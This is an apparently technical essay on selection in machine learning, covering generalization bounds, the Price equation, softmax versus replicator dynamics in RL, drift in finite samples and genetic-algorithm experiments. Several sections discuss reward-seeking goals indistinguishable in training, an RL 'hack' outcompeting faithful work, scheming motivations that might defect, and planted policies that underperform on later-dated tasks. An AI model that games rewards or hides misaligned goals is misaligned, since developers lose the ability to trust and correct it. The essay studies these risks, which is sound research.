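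This result has limited practical force because the problems people care about are not a random draw from all possible functions. Nearly all of those functions are patternless, meaning that no description of them is much shorter than a complete list of their values. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that real learning problems share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. That may well explain why the networks succeed so widely, but supporting the claim requires evidence about both the world and neural networks.

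### The random-label experiments

Neural network researchers had a similar argument about why networks with more parameters than training examples do well on new examples. The standard answers were theorems that bound the gap between a model's error on its training data and on new data.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested these answers by training the same networks on the same photographs twice, first with the true labels and then with random ones. The photographs came from CIFAR10, a collection of small images in ten classes. One network with about 1.6 million parameters fitted its training data perfectly both times. It classified 85.75 per cent of new photographs correctly after training on the true labels, and 9.78 per cent after training on the random ones, which is no better than guessing.

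The architecture, training method and number of parameters were the same in both runs. Some of the standard bounds depend only on how flexible the class of models is, and another, called uniform stability, depends only on the training algorithm. None of them depends on the labels, so each has the same value for the network that learned something and the one that learned nothing. The two sets of labels correspond to functions A and B.

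Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why the older theory worked for sufficiently simple classes of models. For such a class, training error and true error are probably close whatever the data, and random labels would produce a high training error. The theorem holds for every problem and is still useful because it uses the training error measured on the particular problem. But large networks can reach zero training error on any data, so their training error no longer distinguishes success from failure.

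The sequel supports the same diagnosis. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that bounds known for decades pass the random-label test. In a simple version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training examples and K is the number of bits needed to store the trained model in a code fixed in advance. Take 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05. A model that fits them perfectly and compresses to 2,000 bits has a true error of at most about 12 per cent. A model that has memorized 50,000 random labels from ten classes must contain those labels, which takes about 166,000 bits, and the bound is then 107 per cent, which guarantees nothing. Wilson cites an actual bound of this general kind of 16.6 per cent for a network with millions of parameters trained on CIFAR10.

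Wilson concludes that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization. Sterkenburg and colleagues disagree. They point out that compression-based bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data are compressible in the chosen code, which depends on an assumption about the learning problem. They know of no theorem showing that simple individual models generalize better regardless of the problem. Wilson would reply that a badly chosen code makes the bound loose but never false. Both can be right, because the bound applies to a particular network after someone has trained and compressed it, and gives no assurance beforehand that training will produce a compressible one.

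### Theorems about the agents that remain

Some researchers hope for general results that directly concern agents. In *Selection Theorems* (2021), John Wentworth uses the term for any result about "what agent type signatures will be selected for" in a broad class of environments. A type signature specifies what kind of thing an agent's goals and world model are, and how they connect to each other and to the agent's surroundings. Wentworth's examples include coherence theorems, which show that, under certain assumptions, any strategy that no other strategy beats in every respect is equivalent to maximizing the expected value of some utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes.

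Another example is the Kelly criterion for betting. On an even-money bet with a 60 per cent chance of winning, a gambler who repeatedly stakes 20 per cent of their wealth gets the fastest long-run growth, about 2 per cent per round. If they always stake half, their wealth shrinks by about 3 per cent per round. After many rounds, the Kelly gamblers in a casino will own nearly all the money.

But this holds only if the casino had any Kelly gamblers to begin with. If everyone stakes half their money, selection among them produces no Kelly gambler, and the theorem is still true. Wentworth says explicitly that a selection theorem need not discuss selection at all and may just state a property of the best possible agents. Such results describe what an agent is like if selection has succeeded. They don't give the probability that selection will succeed, which depends on the variants available and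 on how the search moves between them.

These theorems also leave most of a goal's content open. The Kelly criterion sets the size of a bet but not what the gambler wants the money for, and the coherence theorems are compatible with any utility function. DragonGod, a commenter on Wentworth's post, is enthusiastic about the programme but doubts whether the theorems get even the form of a goal right. The coherence theorems assume preferences that never change, do not depend on the path taken and rank every pair of options. Financial markets do not fit this description, yet they are hard to exploit, and language models before further training do not look much like agents. The programme could still help someone who already has reason to think a search will succeed, because it would narrow down what the search can produce.

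### From a successful search to the intended goal

The argument about search also applies to goals, with "the trained system has the intended goal" in place of "the search succeeds". A general result about selection for reward is true whether or not the system has that goal, so the result alone gives no reason to think the intended goal more or less likely.

Adding the system's training score may not help either. If a developer of the system trained in red-door mazes gives odds of four to one that it seeks doors and not red things, a perfect score leaves those odds unchanged. This case is harder than that of functions A and B, where one more generation revealed the difference because the search tried 111 and measured its fitness. A million more mazes with red doors would not reveal whether the system seeks doors or red things.

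Something other than reward then determines which system training produces. Wilson notes that in ordinary training, too, once many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, the loss no longer determines which one the procedure selects. A preference for simpler goals would not determine the goal by itself, because, as Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, the simplicity of an individual model depends on the language used to describe it. "Go to red things" is short and "go to doors" is long when described in pixels, but "door" is a single word in a vocabulary of household objects. Only evidence about the network can show which description is closer to how it represents a maze.

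Developers can add mazes with blue doors, so that seeking red earns less reward. This works against any rival goal that sometimes scores lower than the intended one, but not against reward-seeking, which means choosing actions because they are expected to score well with the grader. A reward-seeker scores the same as an equally capable system with the intended goal wherever the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, and higher where the grader makes a mistake. Selection on the score therefore never favours the intended goal over reward-seeking. Confidence in the intended goal has to come from something else, such as the goals the network had before RL began or its behaviour in tests that do not feed back into training.

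## The Price equation and what it can say about training

The Price equation covers any measurable trait in any population that gives rise to another, while the schema theorem covers only patterns in strings under one algorithm. The equation splits the change in a trait's average into a selection term, which comes from some individuals multiplying more than others, and a transmission term, which comes from offspring differing from their parents.

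### Derivation

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the equation from definitions alone. Let qᵢ be the share of parent i in the population, zᵢ the value of its trait, and q′ᵢ the share of the next population that descends from it. Its multiplier is wᵢ = q′ᵢ/qᵢ, which is its fitness divided by the average fitness. If its offspring have an average trait value of zᵢ + Δzᵢ, the average in the next population is

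Σ q′ᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) = Σ qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) = E(wz) + E(wΔz)

where E is the average over the parents, weighted by their shares. The new shares add up to 1, so E(w) is 1, and the old average E(z) equals E(w)·E(z). Subtracting it leaves E(wz) − E(w)·E(z), which is the definition of the covariance between w and z. The change in the average trait is therefore

ΔE(z) = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The first term is the selection term and the second is the transmission term. In the population of 50 green and 50 brown beetles, let z be 1 for green and 0 for brown. Green beetles have three offspring against an average of two, so their multiplier is 1.5, and the brown beetles' multiplier is 0.5. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.25. If offspring have the same colour as their parents, the transmission term is zero and the green share rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If every newborn is equally likely to be green or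 brown, the covariance is still 0.25, but the offspring of green parents average 0.5 less than their parents and the offspring of brown parents average 0.5 more. The transmission term is then 0.5 × 1.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, which cancels the selection term, so the green share stays at 50 per cent.

Transmission can outweigh selection, so a trait can spread even while selection acts against it. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each learning from five singers of the previous generation. In three versions of the simulation, songs became simpler along almost the same curve. In the first, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot details. In the third, they preferred teachers with complex songs but forgot so much that the songs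 still became simpler.

The selection part of the schema theorem is a special case of the Price equation. Let z be 1 for strings that match a schema H and 0 for the rest, and let P(H) be the share of strings that match. A string's multiplier is its fitness divided by the population's mean fitness F. If f(H) is the mean fitness of the matching strings, the covariance between the multiplier and z is P(H)·f(H)/F − P(H). Adding the old share P(H) gives P(H)·f(H)/F, which is Holland's expected share after selection.

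Crossover and mutation belong to the transmission term, because they make offspring differ from their parents. In Wright's population of five strings, those matching `*0*1*` have exactly average fitness, so the covariance is zero and the expected rise in their share, from 40 to about 41 per cent, comes entirely from the transmission term.

### The population in a training run

Soubki and colleagues apply the equation to a language model, treating each pair of prompt and output as a member of the population. If the mix of prompts stays the same, the multiplier w is the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before.

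Suppose that 20 per cent of a model's outputs have a confident tone, and that a training step multiplies their probabilities by 1.5 on average. The covariance between confident tone and the multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.1, so confident outputs rise to 30 per cent. Because probabilities must sum to 1, those of the other outputs must be multiplied by 0.875 on average.

This case has no transmission term, because a text that sounds confident before the update still sounds confident after it. Soubki and colleagues distinguish traits like this from internal ones, such as how strongly a concept is active inside the network. An update may change how the network represents the concept, so the same text can have a different score afterwards. A goal is also an internal trait. The model might give the same answer because of one goal before an update and another after it, and a reader could not detect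 the change from the text alone.

Because w is the new probability divided by the old, the covariance accounts for every change in a visible trait, whatever its cause. The word "selection" is therefore misleading if it suggests that the reward caused the change. The equation would still hold if a developer replaced the model with an unrelated one that produced the same outputs with different probabilities. Soubki and colleagues find that the covariance matches the measured changes in small models, which confirms that their estimates are accurate but does not confirm any theory about reward.

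Connecting w to reward takes an assumption about the training method. The simplest is

w = 1 + η(r − R)

where r is the reward of an output, R the average reward and η the size of the step. The covariance is then η·Cov(r, z), and a trait spreads in that step exactly when it goes together with high reward.

### Closure

Like a schema's advantage, the multiplier of 1.5 cannot last, because after four steps the confident outputs would make up 101 per cent of all outputs. Applying the equation requires a new covariance at each step, and the first step does not determine the later ones.

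For example, suppose that 20 per cent of a model's outputs are confident, that half of all outputs are correct, and that three quarters of the confident ones are correct. Suppose also that the grader rewards only correct answers, and that a drastic training step doubles the probability of every correct output and eliminates the wrong ones. The confident share is multiplied by 1.5 and rises to 30 per cent. Every output is then correct and earns the same reward, so the covariance is zero and the share stays at 30 per cent. Now suppose instead that the grader rewards the confident tone itself. The first step multiplies the probability of every confident output by 1.5 and that of every other output by 0.875, and later steps keep the same ratio between the two factors. The confident share again rises from 20 to 30 per cent, but then continues to 42, 56 and 68 per cent. The covariance in the first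 step is 0.1 in both cases.

A closure is an added assumption that lets someone run the equation forward. The fixed ratio in the second case is one. That case is easy because it has only two types, so the average trait determines the whole population, as *A stochastic version of the Price equation* points out. A trait that varies continuously needs more. Suppose that w = 1 + b(z − z̄), where z̄ is the average trait and b a constant, and that offspring have their parents' traits. The selection term is then bV, where V is the variance of the trait, and the variance in the next generation is

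V + bM₃ − b²V²

M₃ is the third moment, which measures how lopsided the distribution is. Predicting M₃ requires the fourth moment, and so on without end. Biologists often stop this regress by assuming the trait follows a normal distribution, because the mean and variance of a normal distribution determine all its other moments.

Even a good closure may not favour the fittest type. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* proves that a finite set of types settles into a unique mixture if their fitnesses and the rule by which types turn into one another never change, and every type can eventually lead to every other. But if every offspring has a 1 per cent chance of being type 1 and a 99 per cent chance of being type 2, whatever its parent was, type 1 stays at 1 per cent of the population however high its fitness is.

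The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank argues in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) that critics are wrong to call the equation's need for closure a defect. Given the assumptions of population genetics, the equation can predict as far ahead as population genetics can. That is a fair defence, but it also means that the forecasts are only as good as the added assumptions.

No comparable assumptions are available for language models. Soubki and colleagues describe their equation as an accounting mechanism and say that a forecast would need a closure for both the changing policy and the measurement of traits. The closure would have to determine how rewards change the probabilities of outputs, including outputs the model did not sample, and predict which traits will correlate with reward once the model has changed.

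### Is the equation empty?

*The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) reports that Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield criticized the Price equation as a mere tautology. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's answer that his team will win its next match "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that this is exactly what a child learning the game needs to hear. In his view, the equation defines selection in a way that covers every case, rather than predicting evolutionary change. Nettle adds that rewriting the description of a change can be useful even if it adds no information. His three song simulations look alike until the equation splits the change in each into two terms.

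*The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* reports that Price told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not distinguish selection pressure from properties of the population. A small covariance can mean that selection is weak or that the trait is rare. For example, if the confident outputs made up 1 per cent of all outputs instead of 20, the same multiplier of 1.5 would give a covariance of 0.005 instead of 0.1.

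Both sides agree that the equation is true and that it predicts nothing by itself. In training, developers can use it to decide what to measure. If an undesirable trait is present in 1 per cent of outputs, a multiplier of 1.5 shows that the last update amplified it, even though an increase of half a percentage point might look like noise. But the developers must already have thought of the trait and found a way to score it.

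### A general law of learning

The most ambitious use of the equation is in Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. There the individuals are alternative settings of a system's parameters, and the traits are the parameters themselves. The selection term for a single parameter equals its variance times the slope of a straight line fitted to w. With many parameters, the variance becomes a table M of variances and covariances, and the slope becomes a list f. Frank adds the transmission term as a bias b and random noise as ξ:

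Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here f is the force that pushes towards better performance, and M is the metric, which determines how far a given force moves each parameter. If the alternative settings become increasingly alike, the population shrinks to a single setting θ, the fitted slopes become ordinary gradients, and M has to come from something other than population variance. In plain gradient descent, M is a constant step size. In Newton's method, M comes from the curvature of the performance function. Momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the current one, is part of b. Adam, a common method for training neural networks, combines momentum with a separate step size for each parameter.

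Frank says that the law is not an empirical hypothesis, and that at this stage it is "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". No update could contradict it, because b and ξ can account for any change that Mf does not. The law is still useful for comparing algorithms, and the comparison shows a large difference between gradient descent and evolution.

Suppose performance improves equally fast with two parameters, so that f is (1, 1). Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 raises both by 0.1. A population with a variance of 0.1 in the first parameter and none in the second raises the first by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged. As Frank notes, natural processes determine M in biology, while the designer of a learning algorithm chooses it. Selection cannot turn a population of green beetles brown until a mutation occurs, but gradient descent can move in a direction without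 existing variation. An argument that relies on a lack of variation in evolution therefore does not necessarily apply to gradient descent.

### How far training is selection

Some training methods do select among alternative parameter settings. In neuroevolution, a program makes random changes to a network's parameters and keeps or rejects them according to their effect on performance. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) prove that a version of this method is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise if the mutations are very small. The noise disappears when averaged over many runs, because most of the changes that survive point downhill and their sideways components cancel out. This result supports comparing gradient descent to evolution by small mutations, but not to evolution by sexual recombination or large mutations.

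Evolution strategies are an intermediate case. They draw a population of parameter settings from a bell curve, score them all, and move the curve towards the better ones. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) points out that these methods do not track the frequencies of individuals. The next population comes from the new curve, so individuals vary and have scores, but none has offspring of its own.

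In RL for language models, where the possible outputs form the population, a softmax function calculates their probabilities from numbers called logits, making each probability proportional to e raised to the power of its logit. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, show that gradient ascent on the average reward changes logit i at the rate

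pᵢ(rᵢ − R)

where pᵢ is the probability of option i and rᵢ its reward. Under the replicator equation, the rate would be just rᵢ − R. The extra factor pᵢ means that an option gains from being common as well as from scoring well.

The difference between the replicator equation and the softmax gradient can change which behaviour training favours first. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a system can do a task faithfully, which works 80 per cent of the time, or use a hack that always earns the reward. Suppose it starts with probabilities of 20 per cent for the faithful attempt, 5 per cent for the hack and 75 per cent for failure. The average reward is then 0.21, which the hack exceeds by 0.79 and the faithful attempt by 0.59. Under the replicator equation, the hack gains on the faithful attempt from the beginning because 0.79 is more than 0.59. The softmax gradient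 also multiplies each figure by the behaviour's probability, so the faithful attempt gains on the hack at first, because 0.2 × 0.59 is more than 0.05 × 0.79. With enough training the hack wins under both rules, so the outcome depends on when training stops.

Updating with the natural gradient removes the extra factor. This method measures the length of a step by how much the step changes the probabilities, and Barzdukas and colleagues show that it leads exactly to the replicator equation. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives a similar result for the tabular case, in which every action has its own adjustable logit.

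*Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) identifies a practical drawback of the replicator version, which is that its updates are noisier. Estimating an action's value from samples requires dividing by the action's probability, to correct for how rarely it appears. In the softmax gradient, the factor pᵢ cancels this division. The replicator version lacks that factor, so an action with a probability of one in a thousand receives a thousandfold correction whenever it appears.

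Language models are also not tabular, because their outputs share parameters. An update that makes one output more probable can therefore change the probability of others that nobody sampled, and the replicator equation has no term for this effect.

### Goals that act alike in training

The red-door problem has occurred in practice. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an RL agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin, which was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin.

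Barzdukas et al. and Geodesic both model such cases as a mixture of fixed policies. Suppose policy A pursues the intended goal and has a weight of 30 per cent. Policy B pursues another goal that produces the same outputs in training, and has a weight of 10 per cent. Policy C always fails and has the remaining 60 per cent. A and B earn a reward of 1, and C earns 0.

Under the replicator equation, A and B grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays at three to one. When C has fallen to 1 per cent, A has about 74 per cent and B about 25. Under the softmax gradient, A receives larger updates because it is more common, and when C has fallen to 1 per cent, A has about 95 per cent and B about 4. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under the softmax gradient, the more common of two equally rewarded top policies always increases its lead.

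If B starts with 30 per cent and A with 10, B ends up ahead by the same margin. The average reward is the same at every moment in both runs, so no one could use the training curve to tell them apart. In Geodesic's version, aligned and misaligned patterns of cognition also produce indistinguishable training runs, but lead to different behaviour in new situations. The result depends on the proportions of the goals before RL begins.

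This may exaggerate the danger, because two goals rarely produce exactly the same outputs. Geodesic suggests that a scheming motivation might lose influence to a faithful one, since a schemer has some chance of defecting. But a small difference in reward changes the mixture slowly. If B fails on one training prompt in a hundred, under the replicator equation it loses only about 5 per cent relative to A by the time C has fallen from 60 to 1 per cent. The mixture is also a simplification, since real training can change the policies themselves as well as their shares of it, and equal rewards need not produce equal changes inside the network.

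### Prompts outside training

Developers care most about a model's behaviour on prompts that training did not include. The Price equation applies there too, but the reward does not determine w. For a small gradient step, the multiplier of output a on a new prompt x is approximately

ln w(x, a) ≈ η ∇J · ∇ln π(a|x)

Here J is the average reward on the training prompts, π(a|x) is the probability of the output, and the dot means multiplying the two lists of slopes entry by entry and adding up the results. The reward appears only in the first list. The second depends on how the network calculates its answer to the new prompt. The output becomes more probable if the two lists point in similar directions and less probable if they point in opposite directions, whether or not the grader would have scored it highly.

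Barzdukas and colleagues built a model in which this effect is extreme. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to imitate a mixture of two policies, "Alice" and "Bob", on multiple-choice questions labelled A or B. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. The resulting model answered as each of them about half the time. They then used RL to reward correct answers, but only on questions labelled A. After this, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent under label A and fell from 40 per cent to zero under label B, although the questions were the same. Training only on label B had the opposite effect. They found the same pattern when they started from three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

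In another experiment, the labels were years. Training on tasks marked 2025 improved the model on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. Further training on the 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on the 2027 tasks. Repeatedly retraining a model on current tasks might therefore fail to correct its behaviour on future ones.

Barzdukas and colleagues planted these policies on purpose and call the results existence proofs, so the results do not show how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained RL agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 environments outside training. They found that salient features drive how the agents' goals generalize. Predicting those goals therefore requires knowing which features are salient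 to an agent, as well as which behaviour earned reward.

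## Finite populations: chance and failed searches in simulated evolution

The schema theorem bounds an expected count for one generation, so it holds for finite populations too, despite the common claim that it requires infinite ones. People need to assume an infinite population when they treat expected counts as actual ones and carry them forward over many generations.

### Expected and actual counts

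Poli (1999), in *Schema Theorems without Expectations*, treats each member of the next generation as a separate trial that yields a string matching the schema with probability α. In a population of N, the number of matches then follows a binomial distribution with mean Nα and standard deviation √(Nα(1 − α)). If 10 strings out of 100 match a schema and are 20 per cent fitter than average, selection alone gives α = 0.12. The expected count is 12 and the standard deviation about 3.2, so the count falls to nine or fewer in about 23 per cent of cases. In a population of 10,000 with the same proportions, the expected count is 1,200 and the standard deviation only about 32, so the count almost never falls below 1,000.

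Poli uses Chebyshev's inequality to turn this into a guarantee about the actual count. The count lies within k standard deviations of its mean with probability at least 1 − 1/k². In the population of 100, setting k to 2 guarantees that the probability of at least six copies is at least 75 per cent, while the true probability is over 98 per cent. The guarantee is loose because Chebyshev's inequality has to hold for every distribution.

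Fogel (2001), in *Can the schema theorem make long-term predictions about schema propagation?*, showed that iterating the theorem's expected values gives false predictions after only two generations. Consider a population of two strings, A with fitness 2 and B with fitness 1. After one round of selection the expected share of A is 2/3, and putting 2/3 back into the formula gives 4/5, or 80 per cent, for the next round. But the actual share in a population of two can't be 2/3. The population contains two copies of A with probability 4/9, one of each string with probability 4/9, and two copies of B with probability 1/9. The correct expectation for the second round is therefore 4/9 × 1 + 4/9 × 2/3, or about 74 per cent. With 100 strings and the same starting shares, the error after two rounds is only about 0.1 percentage points. The larger problem is that the iterated formula leaves out the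 possibility that A dies out.

Fogel and A. Ghozeil also criticized the theorem for misjudging a schema's expected share when fitness scores are noisy. Suppose that A always scores 1, while B scores 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Both average 1, but if the population has one of each, B's expected share after selection is the average of 0.5/1.5 and 1.5/2.5, or about 47 per cent. Poli (2000) replied in *Why the schema theorem is correct* that the original theorem does not apply to this case. He seems to be right, since Holland's formula uses the scores that the algorithm measured and is correct whichever score B gets. The wrong answer, 50 per cent, comes from replacing the measured scores with their averages.

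The Price equation is also exact for a finite population when it describes a change that has already happened, but not when it is used to forecast one. Starting from random births and deaths, Bhat and Guttal (2024) derive the Price equation and other standard equations of selection in the limit of an infinite population. They find that in finite populations, chance can also push the population's make-up in a particular direction.

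### Drift

Without crossover or mutation, a genetic algorithm's random draws follow the Wright–Fisher model, which population geneticists use to study drift, meaning change in a population's make-up caused by chance in finite sampling. Suppose that a new variant starts as a single copy and is 1 + s times as fit as the others. A standard approximation for the probability that its descendants eventually take over the whole population is

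u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

With s = 0.05 and N = 100, u is about 0.095. The favoured variant therefore disappears in roughly nine runs out of ten, although its expected count rises every generation. In about 35 per cent of runs it disappears in the first generation, because none of the 100 draws picks it.

A variant is more likely to take over if it starts with more copies, but a larger population doesn't help a single copy, for which u is still 0.095 when N is 10,000. For k copies, the numerator becomes 1 − e^(−2ks), so 20 copies take over about 86 per cent of the time. A variant that starts with 1 per cent of a population of 10,000 has 100 copies and almost never dies out. In an infinite population, any fixed share means infinitely many copies, so drift vanishes.

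Drift can also spread traits that selection does not favour. As s approaches zero, u approaches 1/N, so a neutral variant takes over a population of 100 in one run out of 100. A variant with a 1 per cent disadvantage does so in about one run out of 300. If neutral variants arise a hundred times as often as ones with a 5 per cent advantage, neutral variants account for about ten in eleven takeovers. In that case, a trait's takeover is weak evidence that selection favoured it. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) applies the same model to text that is repeatedly resampled. If a word has no advantage and occupies k of the M positions, it eventually fills all of them with probability k/M.

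David Goldberg and Jon Richardson described a related problem for genetic algorithms in 1987. If a fitness function has several equally high peaks, the population usually converges on one of them. Suppose that two equal peaks have 50 strings each. Under selection alone, one peak loses all its strings after about 140 generations on average. The expected number on each peak stays at 50 because, over many runs, half end with all 100 strings on the first peak and half with none. Their remedy, fitness sharing, lowers a string's fitness according to how many similar strings there are. If 80 strings are on one peak and 20 on the other, dividing each string's fitness by the number on its peak makes a string in the smaller group four times as fit as one in the larger.

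### Outputs that training never samples

An RL batch is also a finite sample. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that an output with probability p appears at least once among K samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. An output with a probability of 1 in 1,000 therefore appears in about 40 per cent of batches of 512 samples, and in less than 1 per cent of groups of eight.

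Training never directly reinforces an output it never samples. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) note in *F-GRPO* that the probability of such an output can change only indirectly. It may fall because the probability of sampled outputs rises, or it may change because the same parameters produce both sampled and unsampled outputs.

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes a task in which the model must enter a three-colour passcode. When the code was green-blue-red, the model already succeeded in 60 per cent of its attempts, and GRPO raised this to 100 per cent within eight updates. When the code was red-red-green, groups of 256 attempts contained no success, so every reward was zero and the model learned nothing. Someone who kept a list of failed codes would eventually have found the right one, but GRPO does not keep such a list.

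Chance also affects outputs that training does sample. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, simulated a policy with 300 possible responses, including two sets of 20 correct ones that began with equal probability and earned equal reward. The two sets stayed equally probable in the limit of infinitely many samples, but their probabilities diverged with groups of 8, 16 or 32 samples, usually faster in the smaller groups. In a larger experiment, which included sets of unequal size, one set became so improbable in 832 of 900 runs that the expected number of samples from it fell below one per group. The set recovered within the next 200 updates in only 2.6 per cent of those runs.

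This is more severe than biological drift, because a neutral variant that becomes rare by chance is still neutral, whereas the softmax gradient gives larger updates to the more common of two equally rewarded outputs. Consistent with this, Lochab and colleagues found that GRPO collapsed onto an arbitrary one of the correct answers even when they all started out equally likely.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that sampling noise is not the real cause of mode collapse, because maximizing expected reward makes the probabilities of outcomes diverge even without noise. However, the proof assumes the softmax gradient, and the replicator equation does not change the relative probabilities of equally rewarded outputs, so the cause is the update rule as well as the objective. Noise is still necessary to separate equally rewarded outputs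 that start with exactly the same probability.

An unlucky sample can even leave an algorithm repeating a worse action forever. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that this can happen with positive probability if the algorithm too quickly raises the probability of whatever action it keeps sampling. Suppose that after t samples of a poor action, the chance of trying anything else is 1/(t + 1)². The probability of never trying anything else is then ¾ × 8/9 × 15/16 and so on, which converges to one half. If the chance were 1/(t + 1), the product would converge to zero, and the algorithm would eventually try something else.

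Larger groups do not always preserve more rare outputs. Plyusov and colleagues calculate how often a group changes the policy but contains none of the rare correct answers. If half of all answers are correct and 5 per cent of all answers are of a rare correct kind, this happens in 45 per cent of groups of two, 66 per cent of groups of eight and 19 per cent of groups of 32. Groups of two often miss the rare kind, but they also often contain only correct or only wrong answers, and GRPO then changes nothing.

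Their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, fit this pattern. With groups of 2, 8 and 32, the model averaged 36.2, 37.3 and 39.2 per cent on mathematics problems when it had one attempt at each. When it had 256 attempts and needed only one to be right, it scored 75.0, 64.1 and 70.1 per cent. Compared with groups of two, groups of eight made the model slightly more reliable on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems it could solve within 256 attempts.

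Sampling noise can affect which goal a system learns only if the competing goals produce different outputs in training. If two goals always lead to the same answers, a lucky sample reinforces both. If they lead to different answers that earn the same reward, early luck may decide which one survives.

### The Royal Road experiments

Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and John Holland designed the Royal Road functions to test the building block hypothesis under the conditions that should favor it most. The simplest function, R1, divides a 64-bit string into eight blocks of eight bits and adds 8 to the string's fitness for each block of all 1s.

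Mitchell and colleagues ran a genetic algorithm and three hill climbers 200 times each on R1. The genetic algorithm needed an average of 61,334 fitness evaluations to find the best string. Random-mutation hill climbing, the simple hill climber described earlier, needed 6,179. The other two climbers, steepest-ascent and next-ascent, never found the best string within 256,000 evaluations. They move only when a flip raises fitness, and on R1 most flips leave it unchanged. The random-mutation climber can move between equally fit strings until it completes a block.

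The genetic algorithm was slow mainly because of hitchhiking, in which a trait that is not itself favoured spreads because it occurs together with something that is. When a string completes a block, its descendants spread quickly and carry any 0s it had elsewhere. Once every string has a 0 in some position, crossover cannot supply a 1 there, and the algorithm has to wait for a mutation. The effect is strongest next to the completed block, because crossover rarely separates neighbouring bits.

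Hitchhiking of this kind requires a finite population. A random population of 512 strings contains on average two in which a given block is complete. If there are exactly two, these first carriers of the block both have a 0 in about 14 of the other 56 positions. In an infinite population, half of the carriers would have a 1 in each of those positions. The schema theorem holds in both cases. A schema that contains the complete block and a useless 0 has above-average fitness, so the theorem predicts that it will spread too.

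Mitchell and colleagues then calculated how fast a search could be if it worked as the hypothesis describes. Their idealized algorithm draws a new random string at every step, recognizes any block it has not yet found, and immediately adds that block to a saved string. For N blocks of K bits it needs about

2ᴷ · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

evaluations, or about 700 for R1. The random-mutation climber takes roughly N times as long, because each flip tests only one block and many flips are wasted on blocks that are already complete.

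Unlike a real genetic algorithm, the idealized one starts with information about which blocks matter. To approximate it, a real algorithm needs a large population, slow selection and enough mutation to keep both 0s and 1s in every position. Selection must still be strong enough to preserve completed blocks, crossover must join them quickly, and the string must have enough blocks for the factor of N to matter. These requirements conflict. For instance, more mutation preserves variety but also destroys completed blocks.

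A revised function, R4, suited the genetic algorithm better. It had 16 blocks and rewarded progress in smaller steps, which slowed selection. Over 37 runs, the genetic algorithm assembled four adjacent blocks about twice as often as the random-mutation climber, and faster. Neither algorithm reached the next level within a million evaluations.

Belding (2001), in *Potholes on the Royal Road*, instead made the function harder for hill climbers by subtracting 0.1 from the fitness of strings with certain extra 1s beside a complete block. A climber then had to accept a small loss before completing the next block. The genetic algorithm found the best string in 48 of 50 runs, after 65,063 evaluations on average, and four hill climbers never found it. But when Belding changed the random-mutation climber to accept losses of up to 0.1, it found the string in all 50 runs, after 6,244 evaluations on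 average.

R1 was a favourable test for the genetic algorithm, so its failure there is strong evidence that fit building blocks are not enough to make such an algorithm fast. Small changes to the rewards or to a competing algorithm led to the later reversals, so a win on one function establishes little. These artificial functions also don't show how often real problems resemble R1 or R4.

Individual runs are also unreliable. *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity* describes how populations on Royal Road functions stay at one fitness level for a long time and then jump, because few mutations lead to a higher level. *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search* reports 500 runs on each of several similar functions where the blocks have to be completed in order. With eight blocks of eight bits and a population of 200 strings, the search took 530,000 evaluations on average, with a standard deviation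 of 210,000. Someone watching a single run during a long plateau could easily conclude that the search had finished.

### Proved running times

A proof can cover every string length and setting, not just those simulated. Many such proofs concern OneMax, the function that counts the 1s in a string of n bits. The random-mutation climber solves it easily. But Doerr (2020) proves in *Lower Bounds for Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms via Negative Multiplicative Drift* that the simple genetic algorithm without crossover almost certainly needs exponentially many evaluations to find even a string with 97.1 per cent 1s, whatever the population size.

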